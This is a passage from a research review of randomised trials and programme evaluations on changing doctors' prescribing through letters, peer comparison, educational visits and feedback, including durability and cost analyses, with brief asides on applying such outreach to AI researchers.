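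The Ontario researchers also randomised the content of the feedback. Emphasising the harms of antibiotics made no significant difference. Adjusting each doctor's figures for their mix of patients did not help either, though it should have answered doctors who believe their patients are sicker than average. A simple report may therefore be enough, at least for antibiotics.

### Medicare's letters about an antipsychotic

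Sacarny and colleagues found a larger effect with sterner letters about quetiapine, an antipsychotic. American doctors often give it to people with dementia to calm them, although it can cause falls, weight gain and other harm. Medicare identified the 5,055 primary care doctors who prescribed the most of it, roughly the top 5%, and randomised half of them to receive three letters, in April, August and October 2015. The letters told the doctors that they prescribed far more quetiapine than their peers and that Medicare was reviewing their prescribing. The control group received letters about an unrelated regulation.

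The warned doctors prescribed 11.1% fewer days of quetiapine than the control group over nine months, and 15.6% fewer over two years. The trial does not show how much of this reduction came from the comparison with peers and how much from the threat of an investigation. Medicare pays these doctors and can cause them serious trouble, so the trial is weak evidence of what a letter from an organisation without such power would achieve.

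Letters from Medicare comparing doctors with their peers do not always work. In an earlier trial, Sacarny and colleagues found that a single such letter to heavy prescribers of opioids and other controlled drugs had no detectable effect. The quetiapine programme sent more letters, and more strongly worded ones, but it also concerned a different drug, so it is unclear which change mattered.

Cutting back on a sedating drug could leave patients more agitated. To check this, Harnisch, Barnett and colleagues (2024) followed these doctors' dementia patients until the end of 2018 in *Physician Antipsychotic Overprescribing Letters and Cognitive, Behavioral, and Physical Health Outcomes*. Patients living at home received 14.8% less quetiapine if their doctor had received the warnings, and the reduction lasted all of the nearly four years studied. In nursing homes, the reduction was only 6.7% and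 came mostly in the first year and a half. Nursing-home staff may have pressed doctors to keep prescribing, as in some of the trials of visits.

Harnisch and colleagues found no significant worsening in nursing-home patients' cognition, behaviour or depression, and no sign that doctors had switched to other antipsychotics. Among patients living at home, the death rate was 0.1 percentage points per quarter lower in the warned group (p = 0.04). That could easily be chance, because the study tested many outcomes without correcting for multiple testing. The absence of harm is more useful, because it suggests that much of the quetiapine was doing these patients little good.

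### Letters about a patient's death

Doctors often don't find out that a former patient has died of an overdose. In San Diego County, Doctor and colleagues used the state's prescription database to trace everyone who had prescribed opioids or similar controlled drugs to people who died of overdoses between July 2015 and June 2016. They randomised by patient, so all the clinicians who had treated the same person were in the same group. Clinicians in the intervention group received a letter from the county medical examiner, the official who investigates such deaths. The letter named the patient and gave guidance on safe prescribing. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Informing Clinicians of a Patient’s Fatal Overdose Changes Their Prescriber Behavior* describes the letter's tone as supportive.

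The trial, first published in 2018, involved 826 clinicians and 167 deaths. Over three months, the total opioid dose that pharmacies dispensed on prescriptions from clinicians who received the letter fell by 9.7% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 13.2%). The USC Schaeffer Center's *Opioid Prescribing Decreases After Learning of a Patient’s Fatal Overdose* reports that these clinicians were also 7% less likely to start a new patient on opioids.

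Part of the effect lasted. *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing* (Doctor, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) found a 7.1% reduction in months 4 to 12, although the confidence interval ran from 0.4% to 13.8%. Clinicians in the letter group still started fewer new patients on opioids, but they no longer wrote fewer high-dose prescriptions.

Opioid prescribing was falling steeply in both groups. By the later period, the average weekly dose had dropped from 328 to 132 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent in the letter group, and from 329 to 142 in the control group.

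Doctor and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have responded to the vividness of a death, to an instruction from an authority or to the feeling of being watched. The trial did not separate these explanations or measure whether fewer patients died, and some patients who lose a prescription may turn to more dangerous street drugs. A similar letter to an AI developer would have to report harm traced to a particular model, and AI has no equivalent of the prescription database that made the tracing possible in this trial.

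In a second trial, *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) randomised 541 clinicians in Los Angeles County to receive either the standard letter or one that added a plan for what to do when the next patient came in with pain. Psychologists call this an if-then plan because it ties an action to a situation the person will recognise. The total opioid dose fell by 12.85% more with the plan than without it (95% confidence interval 6.83% to 18.49%). Because both groups received a letter, this is direct evidence that a specific plan adds to the letter's effect. The comparisons across Cochrane's trials provided only indirect evidence of this.

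The size of the benefit is less certain. The adjusted weekly averages in the same paper were 77 milligrams with the plan and 103 without it, a gap of 25%, so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical method. The plan had a larger effect on clinicians who received more than one letter, which the paper presents as support for repeated letters. But clinicians received another letter only if another of their patients had died, so they may have responded more strongly because of the deaths, or because they had more risky prescribing to cut.

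### Mailings without personal data

These letters all included information about the recipient's own practice, which general bulletins lack. The colourful brochures in the Harvard trial achieved little by themselves. In Ontario, researchers added short messages to a newsletter for nearly 15,000 primary care providers, recommending thiazides, an inexpensive type of blood pressure drug, as the first choice. They based one version on a psychological theory of how people form intentions. The messages did not increase first-choice use of thiazides (*Printed educational messages fail to increase use of thiazides as first-line medication*).

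A trial in British Columbia had a better result. It tested 12 issues of a short, independent bulletin on drug treatment, sent to doctors between 1994 and 1997. The researchers paired 24 local areas by their number of doctors and randomly chose one area in each pair to receive the bulletins several months late, as a control. In the three months after an issue arrived, doctors' use of the drugs it favoured, relative to those it discouraged, rose by 30% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 13% to 52%).

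That 30% is relative, so a share of 10% would become 13%. It covers only patients starting a new treatment, and existing prescriptions are harder to change. No single issue had a significant effect, but 11 of the 12 moved prescribing in the intended direction, which would rarely happen by chance. The effect seemed larger for issues that recommended a drug than for those that discouraged one.

A trusted bulletin can therefore have an effect too small for most trials to detect. Letters about a doctor's own prescribing have a stronger record, but these trials did not randomise doctors between such letters and a general bulletin. The personal letters also tended to come from people with official authority and to go to the heaviest prescribers, who had the most room to change.

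### Harm to the doctors who receive feedback

Trials of feedback usually measure what doctors do and what happens to patients, but Reiff and colleagues (2022) also asked how the doctors felt. In a five-month trial of 199 primary care doctors in one American health system, they showed only some of the doctors how their record on preventive care, such as screening tests and vaccinations, compared with their colleagues'.

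The comparison did not significantly improve preventive care, but it reduced job satisfaction and increased burnout. Job satisfaction was still lower at least four months after the feedback stopped. Reiff and colleagues concluded from the doctors' answers that the feedback had unintentionally suggested a lack of support from their leaders. In one arm, the leaders also received training in supporting their doctors, which reduced the harm.

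This is one trial in one organisation, and the Meeker trial shows that peer comparison can change practice when it concerns a clear mistake that doctors can easily stop making. But a programme that ranks people and measures only their performance would not detect this kind of harm. The remedy also depended on training managers, which an outside organisation writing to AI researchers would have no power to do.

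## Follow-up studies after outreach stops

Few trials measure practice for long after outreach ends. *Sustainability of healthcare professionals' adherence to clinical practice guidelines in primary care* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 11 studies published since 2000 that checked whether staff still followed a guideline at least six months after a programme had finished. The average follow-up was 16 months. The longest was three years, but that study compared a single English practice with one nearby.

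Five of the 11 studies found no significant benefit at follow-up, but some of those programmes may never have had an effect that could fade. The Lisbon trial of visits is an example. Educators offered 120 family doctors three visits of 15 to 20 minutes, each on a different national guideline, and completed 322 of the 360 visits. The researchers measured prescribing 1, 6 and 18 months later and found no significant difference from 119 unvisited doctors at any point. At 18 months, the recommended stomach drug made up 46.3% of prescribing in its class among visited doctors and 47.2% among the others.

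The Lisbon doctors were volunteers who already prescribed better than most in the region, so they had less room to improve. For a few months, the doctors who received visits did slightly better on two of the three kinds of drug, but the differences had disappeared by the end. The researchers took this as a sign that any effect would have worn off, but prescribing varied so much from month to month that the differences may have been noise.

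### The year after the antibiotic trial

A follow-up of the American trial of peer comparison and computer prompts is more informative, because the interventions in that trial had effects that could fade. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues stopped all the interventions and tracked prescribing for another year, over 7,489 visits for infections that antibiotics do not help. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a news report on the study, gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing, with starting rates about one percentage point higher than the original trial's final figures.

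| Intervention, now ended | Start of the year | End of the year | Gap from control at the start, percentage points | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 | 5.5 |

The gap between peer comparison and control narrowed by 3.9 points:

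(14.2 − 4.8) − (11.8 − 6.3) = 9.4 − 5.5 = 3.9

Of the 3.9-point narrowing, 1.5 points came from clinicians who had received the emails prescribing more antibiotics, and 2.4 points came from control clinics that were still improving. So a programme can lose much of its measured advantage while the people it reached slip back only a little. With accountable justification, where clinicians had to type a reason for each antibiotic, relapse made up most of the narrowing, at 4.1 of 6.5 points.

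These gaps overstate each intervention's own effect because many practices received more than one. After adjusting for this, Linder's team found that only peer comparison still had a significant advantage over control. This doesn't show that the effect of peer comparison lasts longer than those of the other two. Suggested alternatives had not produced a significant effect even during the intervention, and a significant result for one intervention but not another doesn't mean their effects differ.

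The researchers suggested that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the computer prompts disappeared, whereas peer comparison had not relied on prompts. That could explain why prescribing rose again after accountable justification ended, but the suggested-alternatives group also had prompts, and its prescribing rose by only 1.4 points when they stopped. Perhaps the effort of writing a justification had kept prescribing down, and it rose once clinicians no longer had to write one.

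The clinicians were volunteers from selected clinics, and nobody knows what happened after the first year. Hedt and Gersema report in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* that the researchers warned that the advantage of peer comparison could shrink further, and that Linder suggested clinics might keep the interventions permanently.

### Other programmes that stopped

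*Optimal Antibiotic Use Wanes Without Clinician Feedback*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes a trial in which the effect of feedback almost disappeared after the feedback stopped. Half of the 18 children's practices in the trial received education and feedback on their use of broad-spectrum antibiotics. Use fell from 26.8% to 14.3% in these practices and from 28.4% to 22.6% in the others, so the programme's effect was 6.7 points. Eighteen months after the feedback stopped, use had risen to 27.9% and 30.2% respectively, and the effect was down to 0.7 points. Liu and colleagues list this trial among those with lasting benefits, apparently because they mistook its results at the end of the programme for the later ones.

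After the Philadelphia programme ended, prescribing rose by 13.6 points in the practices that had received feedback and by 7.6 points in the control practices. Without the control practices, the researchers might have attributed the whole 13.6-point rise to the loss of feedback.

*Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* (Harrigan, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) followed 29 practices in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, where clinicians had received one teaching session and then monthly emails comparing them with their peers. They prescribed antibiotics at 35.2% of visits for respiratory illness before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% over the 14 months after the emails stopped. On these figures, about half the improvement remained. But the study had no control group. The later period included more winter months, when doctors prescribe more antibiotics,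 and national efforts to reduce prescribing may have kept the rate below its old level.

Harrigan and colleagues suspect that the effects of their feedback lasted better than those of the Philadelphia programme because their feedback was simpler and came monthly instead of quarterly. This is a guess, because the programmes also differed in their patients and in the prescribing they targeted.

A Dutch trial that Liu and colleagues review had a more durable result. Doctors in the intervention practices met to discuss antibiotic guidelines, drew up an improvement plan and received feedback and booklets for patients. In the first year, antibiotic use fell by 7.6% in these practices and by 0.4% in the control practices. In the second year, it was 4.3% below its original level in the intervention group and 2.0% above it in the control group. The intervention group had lost almost half of its improvement,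 but the difference between the groups only shrank from 7.2 to 6.3 percentage points because antibiotic use had also risen in the control practices.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Long-term outcomes of an educational intervention to reduce antibiotic prescribing*, followed 14 small hospitals in a rural Chinese county. In seven, doctors had received guidelines and training in talking to parents, and had begun reviewing one another's prescriptions every month. The share of children with colds and similar infections who were given antibiotics at these seven hospitals fell from 84% to 37% in six months. A year after the research team withdrew, it was 54%. The control hospitals stayed between 75% and 77% throughout, so in this study the gap narrowed only because prescribing rose again in the hospitals that had received the training.

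After adjustment, the effect in China shrank from 49 points to 36. The 13-point loss was not statistically significant, so Wei and colleagues treat it as no change, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 33, two thirds of the original effect. The follow-up also covered only the county with electronic records, where the programme had initially worked better than in the trial as a whole (49 points against 29). If some of that early success was luck, the effect would have shrunk somewhat even if the doctors had kept up everything they had learned.

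### Prescriptions that need stopping only once

In a trial by Clyne and colleagues in 21 Irish practices, summarised by Rome and colleagues, a pharmacist held a half-hour session with doctors in the intervention group, who also received web-based advice on treating each patient and leaflets to hand out. Afterwards, 52% of older patients in that group had a potentially inappropriate prescription, compared with 77% in the control group, and the improvement held at 12 months. Stopping a long-term drug may take only one decision, whereas doctors decide about antibiotics again with every cold. The improvement could therefore have lasted because nobody restarted the drugs that had been stopped, even if the doctors were no more careful about new prescriptions.

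Publishing a misuse evaluation with each new AI model is more like the antibiotic decision, because a research group has to choose to do the work every time.

The Australian nursing-home programme complicates this explanation, because use of one type of drug stayed down and use of the other did not. *An effective approach to decrease antipsychotic and benzodiazepine use in nursing homes* (Westbury, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) describes the programme, which ran for six months in 13 Tasmanian homes, with 12 others as controls. Pharmacists led two rounds of audit and feedback, staff training and a joint review of residents' sedatives. *A 12-month follow-up study of “RedUSe”* (Westbury, Tichelaar and colleagues, 2011) reports drug use a year after the programme's final measurement.

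In the programme's homes, the share of residents taking benzodiazepines, the class of tranquilliser that includes diazepam, fell from 31.8% to 26.9% during the programme. By 18 months it had fallen to roughly 24%, a quarter below its starting level. The control homes had begun to cut back too, so the programme homes' advantage over them narrowed from 7.5 points to 6.0.

Antipsychotic use returned to its original level. If stopping a drug once were enough, that reduction should also have lasted. But the reduction was small, from 20.3% to 18.6% in the programme's homes. Rome and colleagues report an effect of 4.6 points relative to the control homes. Most of that must have come from a rise in the control homes, where Westbury and colleagues found no significant change. The study was also not randomised, so the homes may have differed in other ways that affected how long the changes lasted.

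### Explanations for lasting change

Most of these studies randomised practices to receive a programme or not, which gives good evidence of whether its effect lasted but much weaker evidence of why. None tested the reason directly by randomly assigning some practices to keep the feedback or prompts and others to lose them.

Linder's team suggested that peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image. None of the follow-up studies measured self-image or habit, and the Philadelphia trial shows that a programme with feedback can have almost no lasting effect. The Pennsylvania practices offer a partial test of whether repetition builds a habit. The original trial had randomised when each group of practices started, and the emails stopped for everyone at once, so some clinicians received them for about seven months and others for about twelve. If repetition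 builds a habit, clinicians who received the emails for longer should have relapsed less. Harrigan and colleagues found no such pattern for illnesses that rarely need antibiotics, although five extra months may be too few to make a difference.

Building a change into forms or software should make it last, since nobody has to remember it. Among these studies, the randomised evidence on this covers only what happens when the software is removed. The relapse after accountable justification ended supports the idea, but the small change after suggested alternatives ended does not. Rome and colleagues include a study of a Veterans Affairs health system in Pennsylvania that required prescribers to document a reason for starting certain antibiotics, alongside visits and feedback. Use of these antibiotics dropped at once and kept falling, but the study had no control group, so the decline may have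 had other causes. Reminders and guidelines may also have helped to keep oxytocin in use for a year after the programme in Argentina and Uruguay, but the trial did not test them separately.

There is more evidence for continued measurement, though most of it is indirect. Antibiotic use rose after feedback ended in Philadelphia, in the Pennsylvania practices and, slightly, in Linder's peer comparison group. In China, the hospitals that had received the programme kept reviewing prescriptions after the researchers left, some more rigorously than others. Wei and colleagues interviewed staff at one hospital that had done well and one that had done less well. The more successful hospital reviewed prescriptions every month, aimed to give antibiotics to at most 20% of outpatients and fined doctors about eight US cents for each unjustified prescription. The other reviewed them every three months and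 set its limit at 40%. A comparison of two hospitals can't establish that the reviews made the difference, because a well-run hospital might both hold strict reviews and prescribe carefully for other reasons.

A randomised trial also provides evidence that an effect can last without repeated feedback. Three letters to doctors about quetiapine reduced their prescribing of the drug for nearly four years among patients living at home. But the letters had said that Medicare was reviewing the doctors' prescribing, and some may have believed the review was continuing.

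Staff turnover cannot explain the relapse in the Pennsylvania practices, because Harrigan and colleagues followed only clinicians who had taken part in the programme. Turnover could still make a relapse worse. In the later period, clinicians who had not taken part prescribed antibiotics at 31.1% of visits, compared with 28.9% for those who had. If newcomers handled a fifth of visits, that difference would raise the overall rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. Losing a leader may do more damage. Wei and colleagues suggest a change of leadership as one possible reason why two of the seven Chinese hospitals lost much of their improvement, but they had chosen hospitals for interviews based on results during the trial, so they could learn less about the later relapses.

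Competing commercial messages are a plausible cause of decay, but there is little direct evidence for this. Wei and colleagues cite a trial in Vietnam in which rural clinics began using a blood test that helps identify bacterial infections. Antibiotic prescribing fell by 14 points, but the effect disappeared soon after the study. They attribute this to drug company incentives, patients' demands and pressure on clinics to replenish their pharmacy stocks, but the trial can't separate the effects of the three. The American hospitals that restricted sales visits show that marketing influences what doctors prescribe. The idea that it also weakens the effect of earlier outreach is conjecture, since none of these follow-up studies compared doctors exposed to marketing with doctors shielded from it.

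## Programme records and cost studies of outreach at scale

A permanent programme can repeat its visits before their effects fade, but it has to keep hiring visitors, getting appointments, preparing new material and securing funding. Large programmes in the United States and Australia have reached far more doctors than any trial. However, they did not choose at random whom to visit, so it is harder to tell what the visits achieved.

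### From a trial to a programme

*Academic detailing as a method of continuing medical education* (Dyrkorn, Langaas and colleagues, 2019) describes how a programme started in the Norwegian cities of Trondheim and Tromsø. The visitors were doctors and pharmacists who already worked in clinical pharmacology or drug information. A teacher from an established Australian programme trained them for three days, and at the end they were filmed practising on a local general practitioner. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission, which had only $150,000 to spend, paid for selected staff at health care organisations to learn to make such visits themselves.

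The first Norwegian campaign asked doctors to replace diclofenac, a painkiller that raises the risk of heart disease, with naproxen. Specialists and general practitioners reviewed the research and summarised it in a four-page brochure with four or five main messages. A permanent programme has to repeat this work for every topic. Pennsylvania's programme covers three topics a year (Trombetta and Heller, 2019, *Can Academic Detailing Move the Needle for Patients with Diabetes*).

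In Norway, 213 of the 247 doctors invited (86%) had a visit, close to the 92% who agreed in the Harvard trial. A national programme may reach a much smaller share. Deloitte's *Rapid Review of proposed Quality Use of Diagnostic, Therapeutics and Pathology Program* (2022) found that most topics in Australia's national programme, run by NPS MedicineWise, reached between 27% and 33% of general practitioners. This may reflect how many doctors the staff had time to see more than how many refused. If visits improve practice by a typical 5 percentage points among the doctors reached, reaching 30% of doctors would improve national practice by only 1.5 points.

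Programmes also differ in whom they visit. The Norwegian team invited every general practitioner in the two cities, while Pennsylvania's programme concentrated on those who treated many of the patients it covered. The heaviest prescribers have more room for improvement, but targeting them makes evaluation harder because they differ from the doctors left out.

After the Norwegian visits, diclofenac prescribing fell by 16% in one city and 18% in the other, relative to the rest of the country. The request was easy to follow, since doctors only had to swap one drug for a similar one. There were only two cities, and neither was chosen at random, so other local events could also have contributed.

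### Opioid visits at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In 2015 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former members of the armed forces, began sending its own pharmacists to visit clinicians about opioids. The programme became the largest of its kind in the country. The pharmacists encouraged clinicians to prescribe fewer opioids, check patients' prescription histories and supply more naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. They also gave each clinician feedback comparing their prescribing with guidelines and with colleagues' prescribing.

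*Can Educational Outreach Improve Experts' Decision Making?* (Zhang, 2024) followed 6,416 primary care teams with 5.1 million patients until the end of 2019. By then, 3,397 teams (53%) had received at least one visit. The median visit lasted 39 minutes. Teams spent an average of 103 minutes with the pharmacists in the first three months, and less than 20 minutes a quarter after that.

The VA did not choose these teams at random. Some regional centres started early because they had enough pharmacists or because their managers cared more about the programme. Within each centre, pharmacists worked from a list that ranked clinicians by how many of their patients took opioids and how likely those patients were to overdose. The visited teams therefore prescribed more opioids even before the visits.

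To deal with this, Zhang compared changes in prescribing instead of levels, as Larkin and colleagues did in their study of sales visits. This method is called difference-in-differences. For teams first visited in a given quarter, the effect at any later date is

effect = (visited teams' rate later − their rate just before the first visit) − (unvisited teams' change over the same period)

The comparison group was the 3,019 teams that received no visit during the study. The method gives the wrong answer if the visited teams would have changed faster anyway, so Zhang checked the quarters up to two years before the first visit and found that the two groups had been changing in parallel. Zhang also counted every patient under the team they had in October 2014, so patients who later changed doctors could not distort the comparison. Unlike in a randomised trial, teams that turned down a visit counted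 as unvisited.

The table shows the average effects over the two years after a team's first visit, per 1,000 patients per quarter.

| Outcome | Rate before | Effect | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naloxone prescriptions | 0.45 | Up 0.92 | Up about 200% |
| Opioid prescriptions | 269 | Down 16.6 | Down 6% |
| Checks of patients' prescription histories | 19.2 | Up 1.8 | Up 9% |
| Emergency or hospital care for overdoses, suicide attempts and accidents | 4.8 | Down 0.10 | Down 2% |
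| Deaths | 7.36 | Down 0.08 (not significant) | Down 1% |

The tripling of naloxone prescriptions amounts to less than one extra prescription per 1,000 patients. Among patients on long-term opioids, who need naloxone most, the share who had received it in the past year rose from 3% to 15% between 2016 and 2019 at teams that received no visits. Visits added a further 2.1 percentage points, less than the 4 or 5 typical of randomised trials. Patients reported no more pain than before, which suggests that the opioids they stopped taking had given them little relief.

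The evidence is strongest for naloxone, because prescribing jumped as soon as the visits began and few other explanations fit that timing. Opioid prescribing fell more gradually, from 5 fewer prescriptions in the first quarter after a visit to 30 fewer in the eighth. This may be because clinicians were reducing doses slowly, as the VA recommends. But opioid prescribing was falling throughout the VA, and heavy prescribers may have started to cut back faster than others for reasons unrelated to the visits. The estimated reduction was also about 50% larger when Zhang compared visited teams with teams still waiting for their first visit.

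Zhang estimates that visiting one more team yields a net benefit of $15,306 over two years. This estimate depends mainly on a reduction in emergency and hospital care that was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. It also excludes the fixed costs of running the programme.

*Academic detailing is effective at altering clinician practice and patient outcomes*, a 2026 editorial in the journal *Addiction* by Zhang, Trafton and colleagues, makes the claim in its title about opioid addiction in particular. Zhang's earlier analysis supports this only weakly. The estimated rise in prescriptions of buprenorphine and similar drugs for opioid addiction after visits was about 18%, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish that there was any increase. Bounthavong and Christopher, who co-wrote the editorial, also worked on the VA's own evaluations of the programme.

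VA clinicians are salaried and usually work only for the VA, so they may respond more readily to a programme run by their employer than independent doctors would.

### Diabetes visits in Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania has sent educators to doctors since the early 2000s through a state programme that helps older people on limited incomes pay for medicines. The non-profit Alosa Health trains the educators and prepares the material. The educators make about 2,600 visits a year.

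Trombetta and Heller evaluated the visits on diabetes in 2013 and 2014. They compared 574 visited prescribers with 574 similar ones in counties outside the programme, month by month for a year before and a year after each visit. Overall, the visits made no measurable difference, though two of the four measures shifted slightly. Use of metformin, the usual first drug for diabetes, grew a little more slowly after the visits, the opposite of what the educators wanted. Use of long-acting sulfonylureas, which can cause dangerously low blood sugar in older people, fell by about 1.5 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

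Trombetta and Heller think most prescribers were already following the guidelines, which had been standard for about a decade. This is probably part of the explanation, but the starting rates were not especially high. Only 39% of the visited prescribers' diabetes patients were taking metformin, and 54% were taking a statin to lower their cholesterol. Before the visits, metformin use was still rising by 0.4 percentage points a month, so it had not reached a ceiling. Some older patients can't take these drugs, so the highest achievable rate is well below 100%, but the study did not estimate it. Many of the prescribers had also received visits about diabetes in 2007 or 2009, which may already have persuaded the prescribers who were open to it.

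Alosa Health advertises that more than 95% of the clinicians its educators met in Pennsylvania said the visits affected their decisions. A programme also needs prescribing data because, as the diabetes evaluation shows, clinicians can value a visit that has no measurable effect on what they prescribe.

### Why Australia's programme lost its funding

The Australian government set up NPS MedicineWise in 1998 as an independent organisation to improve the use of medicines. Its staff visited doctors, ran group discussions, sent letters about prescribing and published the journal *Australian Prescriber*. Its main grant rose from A$11.0 million in 2001–02 to A$46.7 million in 2013–14, then fell to A$30.5 million in 2018–19 (Department of Health, 2022).

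The grant came with savings targets, which from 2015 were A$70 million a year on medicines and A$13 million on medical services such as scans. From 2001 to 2018, NPS MedicineWise reported A$1.06 billion in savings on medicines. If that figure is right, the programme saved almost twice the roughly A$573 million it received in grants.

NPS MedicineWise calculated the savings by comparing actual government spending with a projection of past trends. This method can make a fall in prescribing caused by a new guideline or a safety scare look like an effect of the programme. Sansom (2019), in *Review of the Quality Use of Medicines Program’s Delivery*, accepted the general approach but could not validate the results. The reports gave no confidence intervals and did not show how much the savings depended on particular assumptions.

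Sansom also found that the grant appeared to be subsidising commercial work, some of it for drug companies, and that taking their money had damaged the organisation's reputation. The savings targets seemed to lead the organisation to pass over topics that might improve health without saving money. Even so, almost everyone Sansom consulted valued the organisation's work, and the review recommended continuing the grant under tighter conditions.

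In March 2022, the government announced that it would end the grant. It planned to give the organisation's coordinating role to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care and let other bodies compete to provide the education. The health department expected less duplication, better coordination, wider reach and better value for money. After an election in May, the new government asked Deloitte to review the decision.

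Deloitte supported the plan, though it warned that nobody had tested whether other organisations could do the work. It criticised the programme's reliance on labour-intensive visits that reached fewer than a third of doctors for most topics. It accepted that NPS MedicineWise had met its 2020–21 target for medicines, with estimated savings of A$74.3 million, but savings on medical services were only A$3.5 million. It could not verify the much larger totals the organisation claimed for the previous five years.

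The minister then went ahead with the cut, and NPS MedicineWise, which had 170 staff, announced in September that it would close at the end of the year. Woodley (2022), in *NPS MedicineWise to 'cease operations' at the end of 2022*, quotes the organisation's statement that its programmes and resources reached every general practitioner. That could be true only if the organisation counted material such as the journal as well as visits.

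AusDoc's *Review ‘unable to verify’ NPS MedicineWise claim it saved millions* describes Deloitte's report as having urged the government to defund the organisation, but the budget decision came before the report. The unverified savings and limited reach therefore better explain why the new government kept the cut than why its predecessor made it. Mintzes and Vitry (2023) wrote in an editorial on the closure, *Australia to lose agency dedicated to better quality medicine use*, that the reason for it remained unclear. Neither Sansom nor Deloitte concluded that the visits had failed to change prescribing.

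NPS MedicineWise could have made its savings easier to check by visiting regions in a random order. Doctors still waiting for a visit would then have served as a control group, and nobody would have missed out permanently. Any programme that can't reach everyone at once could do the same.

### When a good treatment is not worth promoting

Even an effective visit costs money, and Mason, Freemantle and colleagues (2001), in *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals?*, worked out how to include that cost. Economists usually judge a treatment by its cost per year of life gained. Mason and colleagues added the cost of persuading doctors to use it, spread over the patients who benefit as a result:

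cost per life-year of promoting a treatment = T + c ÷ (d × n × p × e × b)

T is the cost per life-year of the treatment, and c is the cost of outreach per practice. The effect lasts d years, n is the number of patients in the practice, p is the share of them with the condition, e is the increase in the share of those with the condition who are treated as recommended, and b is the life-years gained by each extra patient treated.

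Mason and colleagues took their figures from an English trial in which pharmacists visited general practices to promote guidelines. About 70% of the practices approached accepted a visit. Each guideline cost about $608 per practice, and the visits increased recommended treatment by 5.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 8.7), assuming a baseline of 40%. Mason and colleagues assumed that the effect lasted one year.

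One guideline recommended ACE inhibitors, drugs that prolong life in heart failure. A practice of 5,690 patients would have about 55 with heart failure (0.96%), so a 5.2-percentage-point increase in prescribing means 2.8 more patients treated. They gain an average of 0.48 years of life each, or 1.36 years in total. The $608 spent on outreach therefore comes to about $446 per life-year. Adding the $2,156 cost of the treatment itself brings the total to $2,602 per life-year, which is still very good value.

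Another guideline recommended older antidepressants, which worked as well as newer ones and cost $75 less per patient. In the same practice, about 142 patients (2.5%) would be taking antidepressants, and the visits would switch 7.4 of them to the older drugs. At $608, the visits would cost $82 per patient switched, $7 more than the saving. A health service would therefore lose money by paying for visits to encourage the switch, even though it would be sensible for a doctor to choose the cheaper drug.

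The antidepressant result could easily reverse. If the effect lasted two years instead of one, the cost would fall to $41 per patient and the visits would save money. With a one-year effect, the visits would break even at an improvement of 5.7 points, slightly more than Cochrane's median of 4.8 points for prescribing. The trial was too small to show whether the effect differed between guidelines, so Mason and colleagues used the average for all of them. That average may be optimistic for antidepressants, because Eccles and colleagues found no effect in the other British trial of visits about them.

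The cost of promotion per life-year also depends on how much each patient benefits. Suppose a treatment for the same number of patients also cost $2,156 per life-year but gave each of them only a hundredth of the benefit, or less than two extra days of life. Promoting it would add $44,600 per life-year, more than 20 times the cost of the treatment itself.

Mason and colleagues left out the doctors' time and the cost of writing the guidelines, which the health service was already paying for. A new programme for AI researchers would have to write its own material and spread the cost over far fewer people. But a group that releases a widely used model affects many more people than a medical practice does. The formula also depends on the benefit to each person affected, which is seldom known for AI safety practices.

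### The cost of reaching each doctor

The available figures come from different countries and years and include different expenses, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Method | Reported cost | Approximate cost per contact |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist visits in England, 2000 prices | $608 per practice for each guideline | $150 to $200 per doctor |
| Visits in Pennsylvania, 2008 | About $1 million a year for ten educators | $385 per visit, if they made 2,600 a year |
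| Letters about antibiotics in England, 2014 | £4,335 for 3,227 doctors, excluding staff time | £1.34 per doctor |
| Opinion leaders | No costs in the 24 trials Cochrane reviewed | Unknown |

The cost per doctor in England assumes three or four doctors in each practice. The Pennsylvania budget comes from Eisenhower's testimony to the US Senate (2008), when the programme covered 28 counties, but the visit count is from about a decade later. Zhang's figure for the VA is a net benefit per team, which can't be converted into a cost per visit.

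Australia could have provided the best comparison, because NPS MedicineWise used visits, audits and letters in the same programmes. But Sansom found that NPS MedicineWise did not report the cost of each method separately, so the government could not tell which gave the best value.

At the exchange rate Mason and colleagues used, a letter to a doctor in England cost about $2, roughly a hundredth of the cost of a visit. Writing to every doctor in a practice would cost about $7. If letters about antidepressants switched only half a percentage point of patients to the cheaper drugs, a tenth of the assumed effect of visits, they would cost about $10 per patient switched. Each switch saves $75, so letters would be worthwhile even though visits were not.

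This calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining and analysing each doctor's prescribing data, which England already collected. Before sending letters to AI researchers, someone would have to read and grade their papers and model releases. With only a few hundred or a few thousand recipients, that work could easily cost more than sending the letters.

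## Randomised trials on researchers and software operators

Three trials come closest to testing outreach on AI researchers. They measured how researchers review and revise papers, and none tested a safety practice. In one, at a large AI conference in 2024, language models compared each review with the paper it discussed and wrote suggestions for the reviewer, for about 50 cents per review. Software can now do some of the reading that would otherwise make letters to AI researchers expensive. Trials on website owners are also relevant, because they measured whether people fixed security and privacy faults in their own systems.

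### Feedback to reviewers at an AI conference

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review each paper. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which received 11,603 papers. The aim was to reduce vague criticism in reviews, such as calling a paper "not novel" without explaining why.

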